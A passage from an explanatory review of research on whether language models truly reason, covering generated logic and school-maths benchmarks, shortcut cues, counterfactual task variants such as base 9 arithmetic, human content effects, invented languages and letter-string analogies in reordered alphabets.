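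The two sets also serve as controls for each other. Labels-first problems of depth 6 are not too hard for BERT, since it gets 99.0% of them right after training on that kind, and rules-first problems of depth 2 are not too hard for it either. The scores in the fourth row are also odd because they rise from 53.0% to 69.2% as the problems get deeper. A solver that used forward chaining and sometimes made mistakes should get worse with depth.

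Training on both kinds of data gave good scores on both, but accuracy collapsed again when Zhang and colleagues slightly altered the labels-first method so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding the rule "If quiet, then rude" to the small problem above makes Alice rude as well as tidy, so "loud" becomes true. No added rule could make "tidy" false, because the old proof would still work. Extra rules can turn false answers into true ones but never the reverse, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "true" in any natural sample. In the rules-first set, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

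The more rules a logic problem contains, the more likely its query is to be provable, so a model can do well on large problems without following a single rule. Zhang and colleagues call such a cue a statistical feature. It is a shortcut in the sense used here, but it comes from logic itself rather than careless design. More facts also make the query more likely to be provable, while longer rules make it less likely because three conditions are harder to satisfy than one. How strongly each cue predicts the answer depends on how the problems are sampled, which would explain why a model that relies on these cues fails when the sampling method changes.

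The researchers tested whether BERT used the number of rules as a cue by making a balanced version of the rules-first set, in which half the answers were true for any number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the accuracy of the model trained on the ordinary set fell from 95.5% on that set to 88.3% on the balanced one. They say only use of the rule count can explain this fall, which is a little too strong, because balanced problems seem to be slightly harder anyway. Even a model trained on them scored 94.4% on balanced problems and 97.0% on ordinary ones. Subtracting that difference from the fall leaves between four and five points attributable to the cue. Balanced training also raised accuracy on labels-first problems of depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, which suggests that relying on the cue had lowered accuracy there, though other cues must remain.

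Removing every statistical cue is difficult because nobody can list them all, and each additional cue to balance makes the rare answer rarer. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "true". A balanced set needs as many false answers as true ones, so the program has to generate about 5.5 times as many problems as it keeps. If the rules and facts also have an average length between 2.65 and 2.75, the share of true answers rises to 97.5% and the factor to 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, the figures are 99.1% and 55.6.

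SimpleLogic's test problems were new, so they were not contaminated in the usual sense, but models could still score well on them by using shortcuts. In Kane's terms, the generalisation step failed, because a score on problems from one generator did not represent performance on all problems of the same kind.

### Generated school mathematics

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) reached a much more favourable conclusion with a similar approach in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on iGSM, a set of generated school mathematics problems. In simplified wording, a problem might read: "Each dance studio has 20 backpacks. Each film studio has 5 more backpacks than each dance studio. Central High has 3 film studios. Riverview High has 4 dance studios. How many backpacks does Central High have?"

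All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23, so that large numbers don't add difficulty. Each film studio has 20 + 5 = 25 backpacks, which becomes 2, and Central High has 3 × 2 = 6. The sentence about Riverview High is irrelevant. In the real problems, the sentences are in random order, and the answer is often a total that no sentence mentions, such as the number of backpacks of all types in a school.

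The training data included a worked solution to every problem, and the model had to produce such a solution before its answer. Each solution was a series of short calculations in a fixed format, so a program could check every step. Ye and colleagues also assigned each solution template (the sequence of steps without the names and numbers) to either training or testing, so that no test problem shared a template with a training problem. The harder of their two sets has at least 90 trillion templates, far too many for a model with roughly 100 million parameters to store.

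The models were trained on problems from that set with up to 21 operations and tested on longer ones. A 12-layer model based on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced fully correct solutions to 99.5% of new problems with 21 operations, 96.0% with 28 and 84.3% with 32. The number of layers mattered more than size. At 32 operations, a 4-layer model scored 27.3%, while a 20-layer model about half as large scored 87.4%.

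Ye and colleagues then examined the models' internal states with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to extract a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity while the model stays fixed. After the model had processed the question but before it wrote any step, a probe identified which quantities the solution would need with 99.6% accuracy for problems with 21 operations and 95.5% for those with 32. The models almost never calculated anything unnecessary. The researchers took these results as evidence that the models planned their solutions before writing them.

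A probe can find information that the model never uses. Researchers checked for this by changing a problem's final question to ask about a different quantity, which led the models to include some unnecessary steps. On these re-asked problems with 32 operations, the probe classified 92.0% of all quantities correctly, but only 23.6% of the unneeded quantities that the model went on to calculate. The probe thus tended to make the same mistakes as the model about which quantities were needed, which makes it more likely that both relied on the same information.

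### Why the two studies disagree

The iGSM test was more lenient than the SimpleLogic test in that it changed the length and the templates but kept the same generator, while the SimpleLogic test changed how the problems were sampled. The iGSM test was stricter in that a solution counted only if every step was right, whereas BERT only had to choose between two answers. A cue such as the number of sentences also helps little in writing out a correct calculation.

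The main difference, however, is probably the written steps. BERT had to carry out up to six rounds of chaining internally and learned only from the final answers. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) trained a 10-layer model on rules-first SimpleLogic problems with and without written forward chaining. With the steps, accuracy was 100% on new rules-first problems and 99.9% on labels-first ones, but without them it was much lower on both. Since the kind of problem and the network stayed the same, the earlier studies need not disagree because one used logic and the other mathematics.

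György and colleagues count even 99.9% accuracy as a failure, because a correct rule makes no errors. They also explain why sampling from the whole problem space doesn't guarantee that a model learns the rule. For example, suppose the task is to decide whether one binary number is at least as large as another. "At least as large" and "larger" give the same answer unless the numbers are equal. Two random 20-digit binary numbers are equal about once in a million cases, so a learner could see hundreds of thousands of examples without any evidence of which rule is correct.

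This is a good reason not to infer an exact rule from a high score, but it's less clear that reasoning requires exactness. People who can do long multiplication still make occasional slips, which don't show that they have been using a shortcut. The type of error is more informative than whether there was one, as with BERT's scores that improved with depth.

### Later work on models trained from scratch

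The evidence from iGSM has weakened somewhat since 2024. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on the easier set, where training stops at 15 operations. Their model produced fully correct solutions to 77.0% of problems at 20 operations and 39.7% at 23, compared with the 91.8% and 76.8% that Ye and colleagues had reported. Doubling the training made little difference. However, two runs with the same recipe differed by about ten percentage points in answer accuracy at 23 operations, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

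They also trained a model to give only the answer. It got 87.6% right on problems of up to 15 operations, but the generator produces many more short problems than long ones, so this average mostly reflects short problems. The model was nearly perfect up to five operations but got only 24.7% right at 15 and 18.0% at 20, where always answering zero would give about 15%. The model trained on correct steps got 83.3% of answers right at 20 operations, so written steps help it go beyond its training lengths, though less far than Ye and colleagues found.

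Some correct answers followed invalid solutions. This was true of 31.6% of correct answers at 23 operations, compared with 0.5% at 15. In nearly half of these cases at 23 operations, the checker could not parse the solution, possibly only because of a formatting error. In most of the others, a step used the wrong quantity without changing the final answer, sometimes because the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one and sometimes because a later step multiplied it by zero. These wrong-quantity cases make up about 16% of correct answers at that length, and a score based only on final answers would count all of them as successes.

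Puduppully and colleagues also question the evidence for planning. In the training problems, the question is always about the quantity at the end of the chain of calculations, so a model that works towards the end will look as if it picks out the steps the question needs. When they asked about another quantity instead, the share of correct solutions to 20-operation problems that contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and to 9.6% when the problems had more irrelevant sentences. Most of the extra steps belonged to the original chain. They conclude that short solutions come from how the questions are posed, but their results don't fully support this. Even with more irrelevant sentences, about nine in ten correct solutions contained no unnecessary steps, so the models must usually have taken the new question into account.

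Other experiments support the idea that models trained without written steps often learn part of a solution and guess the rest. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) makes a similar claim about multi-step arithmetic. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives an unusually clear example. The task is to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects into one of 120 possible rearrangements. In some training runs, models learned only whether the result was odd or even, which halves the possibilities, and guessed among the remaining 60, with accuracy close to 1 in 60. In the other runs, accuracy was close to 1 in 120, the rate for pure guessing.

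Models do better when training gives them a way to learn the intermediate steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a one-layer model had to follow a chain of links from a starting point to its end. Training rewarded only correct final answers, but it included simple examples. On chains of 12, the model answered 99.3% of new problems correctly and followed the links step by step in 94.2%. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) withheld part of a simple logical rule from training. The model inferred the missing part from its effects at a later step with 96.7% accuracy when training also adjusted its intermediate predictions, but with only 63.1% accuracy when it did not.

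A model that has learned the steps can still fail when the symbols are new. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems like those in SimpleLogic, with written forward chaining, and then replaced the familiar symbols with ones that had never appeared in training. The standard model failed. Training had taught it never to output the unused symbols, and had also made their internal representations almost identical, so the model could hardly tell them apart. When Lazić and colleagues kept the representations fixed during training, models learned to solve problems with new symbols from the same kind of data. The failure had more to do with the auxiliary demand of telling new symbols apart and writing them down than with deduction, so it is not strong evidence that the model had not learned the general procedure.

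### From small models to large pretrained ones

These small experiments do not directly show how a large pretrained model solves a logic problem. Ye and colleagues declined to claim that their findings apply to GPT-4, the leading model of the time, and *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) gives a similar warning about models trained on large amounts of ordinary text. The BERT results show that a model can score almost perfectly on new items without a general procedure, while the iGSM results show that learning to predict text can produce a general procedure that extends at least somewhat beyond the training examples. Either could be true of a given pretrained model, and the answer could differ between tasks.

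The amount of earlier exposure also matters. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled every stage of training, including a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Models could transfer a skill to a new context during that final stage if pre-training had included at least a little material from that context. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that the gains depended on whether a task lay near the limit of what the model could already do. Outside researchers usually don't know what a commercial model was exposed to earlier, so they can't say whether success on a new puzzle extends a skill far or only slightly.

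Some studies train an existing language model further on generated logic problems. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), reinforcement learning on such problems raised the model's average score on outside benchmarks above its starting value of 49.39%. By Gulliksen's rule about coaching, this suggests that the model learned something more general than how to pass the logic test. However, its accuracy fell to chance on problems about three times as deep as those in training.

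Researchers can use the SimpleLogic cross-test on a pretrained model without knowing its training data. They would sample problems of the same depth and length in two ways and compare the model's scores. A large difference would mean that something other than depth and length affects accuracy, though a cue that works in both samples could leave the scores equal. Balancing a test also takes far less computation than balancing a training set. A test of 1,000 problems balanced for the three cues above would need at least 55,600 candidates, which would take about 12 minutes at the speed Zhang and colleagues report for their 40-core computer. Balancing controls only for cues that someone has thought of, so it makes sense to check the model's written steps too.

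Tests that use unfamiliar symbols need a separate control for the effect of the symbols themselves. Lazić and colleagues found that the unused symbols in Google's Gemma 3 models also had unusually similar representations, though the effect was weaker in the larger models. The smallest model, when trained on logic problems, took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with unused symbols and fewer than 500 with adjectives or letters. The logic was the same in each case, so a researcher who tested only unused symbols could easily have mistaken a problem with the symbols for difficulty with deduction.

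## Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Researchers can change the rules of a problem instead of its symbols. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9. In base 10, 7 + 5 makes twelve, so a solver writes 2 and carries 1. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine. Twelve is one nine and three ones, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1. In both bases, the left column is then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. The procedure is the same, but someone who adds in base 10 out of habit will get the base 9 sum wrong.

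In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) turned the use of familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules into a general method. They write a task as f_w(x), where the function f gives an answer for an input x under background conditions w. When adding 27 and 35, for example, f is addition, x is the pair of numbers, and w is the base. Most tests of generalisation change x, but Wu and colleagues change w while keeping the procedure, and call the result a counterfactual task. A model with a general procedure for adding should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, provided the two are equally hard. The new conditions only have to be less common than the usual ones, so the method mainly tests the effect of task familiarity. Later studies have applied the same idea to reordered alphabets and renamed planning terms.

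### Checking that the model understood the change

A model could also fail in base 9 because it misread or ignored the instruction. To control for this, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check to each variant, a much simpler question whose answer depends on the changed rule. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. The number after 18 is 19 in base 10 but 20 in base 9.

The counting check used 200 numbers in each base, half ending in the base's highest digit and half ending in 0, and models had to give the number that comes next. A model that ignored the instruction and counted in base 10 would still score 50% on the base 9 check, because 21 follows 20 in both bases. Claude 1.3 scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 53.5%, so their failures at base 9 addition are weak evidence of whether they could add in a base they understood. GPT-4 scored 90%, so it correctly answered at least 80% of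 the questions that required carrying.

### Eleven tasks

The arithmetic test used 1,000 two-digit addition problems in each of bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. For the bases other than 10, Wu and colleagues kept only problems whose answer differs from the base 10 answer, so a model that added in base 10 would always be wrong.

The programming tasks used ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. Item 4 of "qrstu" is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. In one task, the model had to predict what a short program would print, and in another it had to write a program. The problems came from HumanEval, a public set of 164 programming exercises.

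The logic task gave several premises and asked whether a conclusion was necessarily true, necessarily false or neither. One author rewrote the premises of 81 problems to contradict common sense, in the style of "All corgis are reptiles. All reptiles are plants." The instructions prohibited outside knowledge, so the correct conclusion from these premises is that all corgis are plants.

The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy on all eleven tasks. GPT-4 was prompted to show its working step by step, except when it had to write a program.

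| Task | Change | Original | Variant | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists start at 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing a program | Lists start at 1 | 82.5 | 40.5 | Same as above |
| Logic | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Finding the main subject and verb | Five other word orders (average) | 76.0 | 68.6 | 97.0 |
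| Locating objects in a room | Rotated compass directions (average) | 98.0 | 15.3 | 100 |
| Drawing objects with code | Upside down | 86.0 | 51.0 | 99.0 |
| Guitar chords | Five other tunings (average) | 42.5 | 17.3 | 100 |
| Naming a note in a melody | Other keys | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| The card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

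Accuracy fell on every task, often by more than 30 points, even though GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension check. In the compass task, the most striking case, GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly in only 15.3% of rooms, slightly less than the 16.7% expected from guessing. Misunderstanding the instruction cannot explain this result, because GPT-4 had to state the new directions in the same answer and did so correctly every time.

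### Evidence that some of the ability is general

Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures specific to the usual conditions. They wrote "partly" because most scores on the variants were above chance. For example, GPT-4 got 38.6% of the sums right in base 9, where the base-10 answer was always wrong, so it must have used the correct base at least some of the time.

GPT-4 scored 53.6% on the chess variant, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Had it kept judging openings by the ordinary rules with its usual accuracy, it would have scored about 12%, because every opening that was legal under one setup was illegal under the other. Its score therefore fits guessing, or a mixture of old and new rules, better than it fits using the old rules alone.

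Scores on the original tasks and their variants also tended to rise and fall together across models and difficulty levels. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign of transferable reasoning, and wrote that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum."

"Reasoning or Reciting?" sees an effect of memorization in longer sums. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% on two-digit sums to 83.4% on four-digit sums in base 10, but from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Stored answers would explain why accuracy held up better in base 10, though a model is unlikely to have stored many of the 81 million possible four-digit sums. More reliable column-by-column addition in base 10 would also explain it. If errors in different columns are independent, accuracy on four digits should be roughly the square of accuracy on two. For base 9 that gives 14.9%, close to the observed 14.6%. The same calculation overestimates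 accuracy in the other bases, including base 10, so independent column errors don't fully explain the results.

With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and reached 99.9% in base 8, the same as in base 10. Wu and colleagues emphasize that a gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16, but it seems at least as important that most of the original gap closed without further training. The 38.6% came from asking GPT-4 to think step by step, and it greatly understated what the model could do when shown the steps.

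### Are the variants equally hard?

A drop in accuracy is evidence of a specialised procedure only if the two versions of the task are equally difficult, and Wu and colleagues admit that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Their selection of sums introduced a small imbalance, because every base 9 sum required carrying, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 do not. This can't explain much of the drop, because even if all of GPT-4's base 10 errors were on sums with carrying, it would have got about 97.6% of those right.

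Comparing the unfamiliar bases with one another is more informative. GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 and 38.6% in base 9, even though base 16 has six extra digits and a much larger addition table, and base 9 is closer to base 10. This ordering matches familiarity rather than difficulty, since programmers often use base 16 and hardly anyone uses base 9. However, the advantage was limited to short sums. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4 scored 9.1% in base 16 and 14.6% in base 9.

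Other variants are harder to defend because they could lower scores even for a solver who understood the new rule perfectly. A musician asked for the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues reply that needing this step may itself show overreliance on the usual key. In the programming task, the original programs have a sensible purpose, from which a reader can partly guess their output. Under ThonPy's rules the same code often does something nobody intended, which makes its output harder to guess.

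In the logic task, Wu and colleagues chose the 81 problems because GPT-4 classified all the premises as true and its classification of the conclusion matched the correct answer. GPT-4 could therefore have got every original problem right by ignoring the premises and judging only whether the conclusion was true, which makes its 98.8% almost useless as a measure of logic. The drop to 82.7% on the rewritten problems mostly shows how much a believable conclusion helps. The 82.7% itself is better evidence of logical ability, though a model might still have got some problems right by swapping the odd words back.

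### People and unfamiliar content

People, too, reason more accurately when the subject matter supports the logically correct answer, which psychologists call a content effect. A classic demonstration is the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 can break the rule. Most people choose D, but many choose 3 instead of 7, even though nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule.

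In another version of the task, the cards represent people in a bar and show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Far more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old than solve the abstract version, although the logic is the same. Training helps less than one might expect, since even academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the abstract versions in earlier research.

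Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and several language models newly written problems of three kinds:

- Simple inferences, such as completing "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." with one of two statements.
- Syllogisms with believable or unbelievable conclusions. "All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors" is invalid, and people usually notice. They are much more likely to accept the equally invalid argument that ends with some students writing essays.
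- Wason tasks with realistic or arbitrary rules, in which everyone had to choose exactly two cards.

On the simple inferences, people and models were accurate and content made no detectable difference. On syllogisms, people and all the models did better when belief and logic agreed. On the Wason task, realistic rules helped people and three of the five models, with weaker evidence for the other two. Giving the models a few examples raised accuracy somewhat but did not remove the content effects.

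Wu and colleagues suggested that people might do worse under unfamiliar conditions when short of time, but not necessarily when they could think and revise. The Wason results support only part of this. Slower people were more accurate, and the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but stayed near chance on arbitrary ones. However, 80 seconds is not long for an unfamiliar logic problem, and nobody was assigned to take longer, so the slower people may have been more careful to begin with.

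### What a human drop excuses

Content effects make most people less accurate under unfamiliar conditions, so a drop in accuracy does not prove that a solver cannot reason. Lampinen and colleagues go further and suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree, and sensitive to content, in both people and models.

But a similar drop in models and people need not have the same cause. Models tended to be less confident on the inferences and syllogisms that took people longer, which suggests a shared cause. On the Wason task, however, people often picked the two cards named in the rule, while models made that error less often and more often picked a card to which the rule does not apply, such as F. Models might also have learned content effects by imitating human text, or because most of the text they learned to predict describes believable situations.

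The size of the drop in accuracy also matters. People's trouble with the Wason task doesn't show how much accuracy they would lose in base 9 after a short explanation, and Wu and colleagues did not measure this. Fascendini and colleagues tested people on the same items in the riddle study, and people did better on the altered versions, so the human comparison counted against the models.

A test is not valid just because people and models share the same weakness on it. If a syllogism test is supposed to measure logic regardless of content, the effect of prior beliefs on scores is construct-irrelevant variance for both people and models. Someone who needs a program to follow an unusual rule is also not helped by knowing that people find such rules difficult.

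### Newer models

The GPT-4 scores above are out of date, since they come from a model released in March 2023. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* uses the same five bases in a later dataset, but the closest recent comparison comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*. They gave eight open-weight reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of one to ten digits. Each model had 32 attempts at every problem, and the base 7 prompts explained when to carry.

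All eight models solved every base 10 addition problem at least once. Base 7 multiplication was much harder: on average, 40% of problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got only 8% of three-digit base 7 sums right on the first attempt but solved 98% within 32. Such sums have hundreds of possible answers, so blind guessing would rarely achieve this. The model could apply the changed rule, but unreliably, and a first-attempt score cannot distinguish this from not knowing how to apply it.

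Some failures may reflect how long the models' working was. Liu and colleagues cut off each attempt at 10,240 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Attempts at base 7 multiplication averaged 7,391 tokens, compared with 2,702 for base 10 addition. Producing long output is an auxiliary demand, and a model that reached the limit before finishing would score the same as one that could not multiply in base 7.

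Content effects have also persisted in newer models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites work that found them across several rules of propositional logic. One possible explanation comes from a 2025 analysis of models' internal workings by Kim and colleagues. According to the summary in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), models learn reasoning mechanisms that are independent of content, but these are entangled with knowledge of the world. That would explain why models score above chance on variants but lower than on the familiar versions.

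*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used a language model to invent rules that contradict the facts, rewrite problems around them and produce new solutions. Fine-tuned models often ignored the stated rule and relied on what they had memorized. The paper's evidence consists of selected failures, which illustrate how models go wrong but give only limited evidence of how often they do.

SemEval-2026, a set of shared research competitions, included a syllogism task that penalizes content effects directly. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the combined score is

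accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

If accuracy and content effect are both in percentage points, a system with 90% accuracy and no content effect scores 90. A content effect of one point lowers the score to 53, and one of ten points lowers it to 26. The test set needs to be large because the score drops so steeply when the content effect is near zero that a few chance errors could change the ranking.

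### Invented languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues used unfamiliar rules to argue for a more favourable conclusion in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026). "Stochastic parrot" is a popular phrase for the idea that language models only recombine patterns in text. The study tested a strong version of this idea, that superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything a model produces. Its prompts described fictional languages without example output, and the correct output went against the usual patterns of English.

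The five setups were GPT-4o, Qwen3 with and without extended thinking, OLMo 2, and a Llama 3 model without instruction training. Each answered every prompt 50 times across three kinds of task.

For the story task, the researchers compared three prompts. The first asked for an ordinary English story. The second listed letter pairs that are rare in English but still asked for an ordinary story. The third presented the same pairs as building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The median share of rare pairs in GPT-4o's stories was 0% with the first prompt, 0.2% with the second and 57% with the third. Listing the pairs was not enough to make the model use them often.

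In the double-verb task, models had to put an irrelevant second verb, marked with "-qw", beside each main verb. When the prompt also specified that the second verb should be unrelated in meaning to the first, the paired verbs were less similar for all the models. This is good evidence that the instruction's meaning affected which verbs the models produced, because related words normally occur together.

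The hardest task was translation, in which the models had to convert sentences between invented systems while following about 15 rules for vocabulary, tense and word order. All the models' answers were closer to the correct answer than random strings were, and Qwen3 with thinking sometimes matched it exactly. In another version, where the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, Qwen3 with thinking had a median similarity score of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 had 0.

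Zimmerman and colleagues call the ability behind these results "meaning-mediated abstraction" and say they do not claim to have demonstrated reasoning. Their argument requires only that some outputs go beyond superficial patterns, so it allows for frequent failure. The exact translations support it best. Searches of eight training corpora for 19 strings from the prompts and answers found only one of them, and only in unrelated contexts, which makes it unlikely that the test items were recalled from training data.

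The other measures are less strict. Random strings are a weak comparison for the first translation task, because a model that copied fragments of the prompt would probably score higher than they do without translating anything. The story prompts differed in wording as well as in the role of the letter pairs, and a copying error left two of the three versions of one prompt identical. Experience with ciphers, grammar exercises or other invented languages could also help a model, even if these languages were new to it. Comparing the models' translations with translations that break a single rule, such as the one for tense, would show more precisely which instructions the models had followed.

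## Letter-string analogies in a reordered alphabet

Letter-string analogies depend on the order of the alphabet, another convention that researchers can change while keeping the task the same. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these problems in the 1980s to study analogy using tasks that require as little specialist knowledge as possible. The problems have no strictly correct answer. The rule "replace the last letter with e" also fits the example and gives i j k e, but researchers usually accept only the answer that follows the more abstract rule.

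Several studies use this reordered alphabet (the spaces only make it easier to read):

xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e

The table shows the same kind of problem in both alphabets. The interval is the number of places the last letter moves.

| Alphabet | Interval | Example | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l | i j k m |
| Ordinary | Two | a b c d → a b c f | i j k l | i j k n |
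| Reordered | One | b f z t → b f z n | p d i c | p d i s |
| Reordered | Two | x y l k → x y l b | t n j r | t n j a |

In the last row, k is the fourth letter of the new alphabet and b is the sixth, so the last letter moves two places. The letter two places after r is a. A solver who reverted to the ordinary alphabet would answer t n j t.

### GPT-3 against students

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu started the dispute with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; journal version 2023). They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 and 57 students six types of letter-string problems: moving the last letter forward, moving the first letter back, extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter, repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, and sorting. GPT-3 scored higher than the average student on most types without any training on the task, and Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded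 that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

In *Response*, a commentary first posted in 2023, Hodel and West (2024) objected that GPT-3 might have learned from web pages that discuss such problems. They reordered the alphabet, widened the interval between letters to two, and tested GPT-3 on 50 problems of each type. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types. It did about as well as on the original problems only at sorting and removing repeated letters, where the answer uses only letters already in the question. On the changed problems, 121 students did about as well as on the originals, although Webb had expected the changes to make the problems much harder for people too.

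GPT-3 also lost accuracy on most problem types when Hodel and West widened the interval between letters but kept the ordinary alphabet, so reordering cannot account for the whole drop.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, kept the interval at one and varied how many letters they moved, from 2 to 20. They also made alphabets out of symbols. Across all alphabets, including the ordinary one, 136 people averaged 75.3% accuracy, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People's accuracy hardly changed from one alphabet to another, but the models' accuracy fell when letters were moved and fell sharply again with symbols.

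### People also struggle with harder items

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), a larger study with 263 people, Lewis and Mitchell added further differences between the example and the question. With one added difference, the example a b c d → a b c e might be followed by the question i i j j k k l l, whose answer is i i j j k k m m. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the alphabets.

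| Added differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 19.5 |

Adding one difference to a problem cut people's accuracy by more than half. In one of the hardest problems, a b c becomes a b d, and the solver must work out what l l x k k x j j x i i x becomes. On problems with three added differences, people and models did about equally badly in every alphabet, so these problems could hardly have revealed an effect of reordering. On problems with one added difference, people also did much worse with symbols than with letters. The finding that people can transfer a rule to a new alphabet without losing accuracy therefore applies only to simple problems.

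### The counting explanation

Like Wu and colleagues, Lewis and Mitchell used comprehension checks. They showed the models each alphabet and asked for the letter before or after a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time in every alphabet, and the previous letter at least 93% of the time. It seemed to understand the new order but did poorly on the analogies.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the reordered problems require counting as well as analogical reasoning. They argued that a model must convert letters into positions in the list to solve the problems, and that language models are bad at the counting this takes. They tested this by giving GPT-4 the ability to write and run programs.

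GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems without code. With code, its accuracy did not differ detectably from people's. The human comparison used 99 people at interval one and 97 at interval two. When Webb and colleagues told the code-running version not to use code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code rather than another feature of that version. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without code helped somewhat, but it still did worse than people.

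In Webb and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the reply, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems at interval one and 30 of 60 at interval two. With so few problems, its true accuracy at interval two could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 62%, so "human level" is a rough description.

Code helped more with some types of problem than others. At interval one, GPT-4 solved all ten problems that required moving the last letter forward. At interval two, it got nine of the ten sequence-extension problems wrong because it treated the interval as one instead of using code to measure it in the example. It did measure the interval in the one extension problem it got right. This is good evidence that counting was what limited GPT-4's performance, although it comes from just ten problems.

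GPT-4 with code scored zero on the 20 problems that required repairing a sequence, but 16 of its answers followed a different rule that also fit the example. Suppose b f g h i becomes e f g h i in the ordinary alphabet, and the model has to change h i r k l in the same way. The expected answer is h i j k l, which repairs the sequence. The rule "replace the first letter with e" also fits the example, but it gives e i r k l.

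### What the errors reveal

In the published reply, 38% of GPT-4's errors fit a valid alternative rule, close to the 39% Lewis and Mitchell had found for people. Webb and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 with code made human-like errors. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the percentage depends on which problem types the errors come from, and alternative rules are especially common in repair and sorting problems. Lewis and Mitchell had sampled errors from every type, while Webb and colleagues counted all of GPT-4's errors, most of which, in the preprint, came from repair and sorting.

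Without code, only 22% of GPT-4's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's sample fit a valid alternative, and 6% of GPT-3's. About a third of both models' errors applied a rule that contradicted the example, compared with 15% of people's errors. The models also sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the new one. Lewis and Mitchell do not report how often this happened, although it would be the most direct evidence of task familiarity. A model that answers t n j t to the last problem in the first table has probably used the ordinary alphabet, whereas a model that miscounts should give a nearby letter of the new alphabet, such as q or h.

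### Does counting explain the drop?

Lewis and Mitchell deny that the problems require counting. A solver can see that n comes after t in the new alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter, and needs only the ideas of "next" and "previous" and the ability to apply them to the list provided. Their view seems right for simple problems at interval one.

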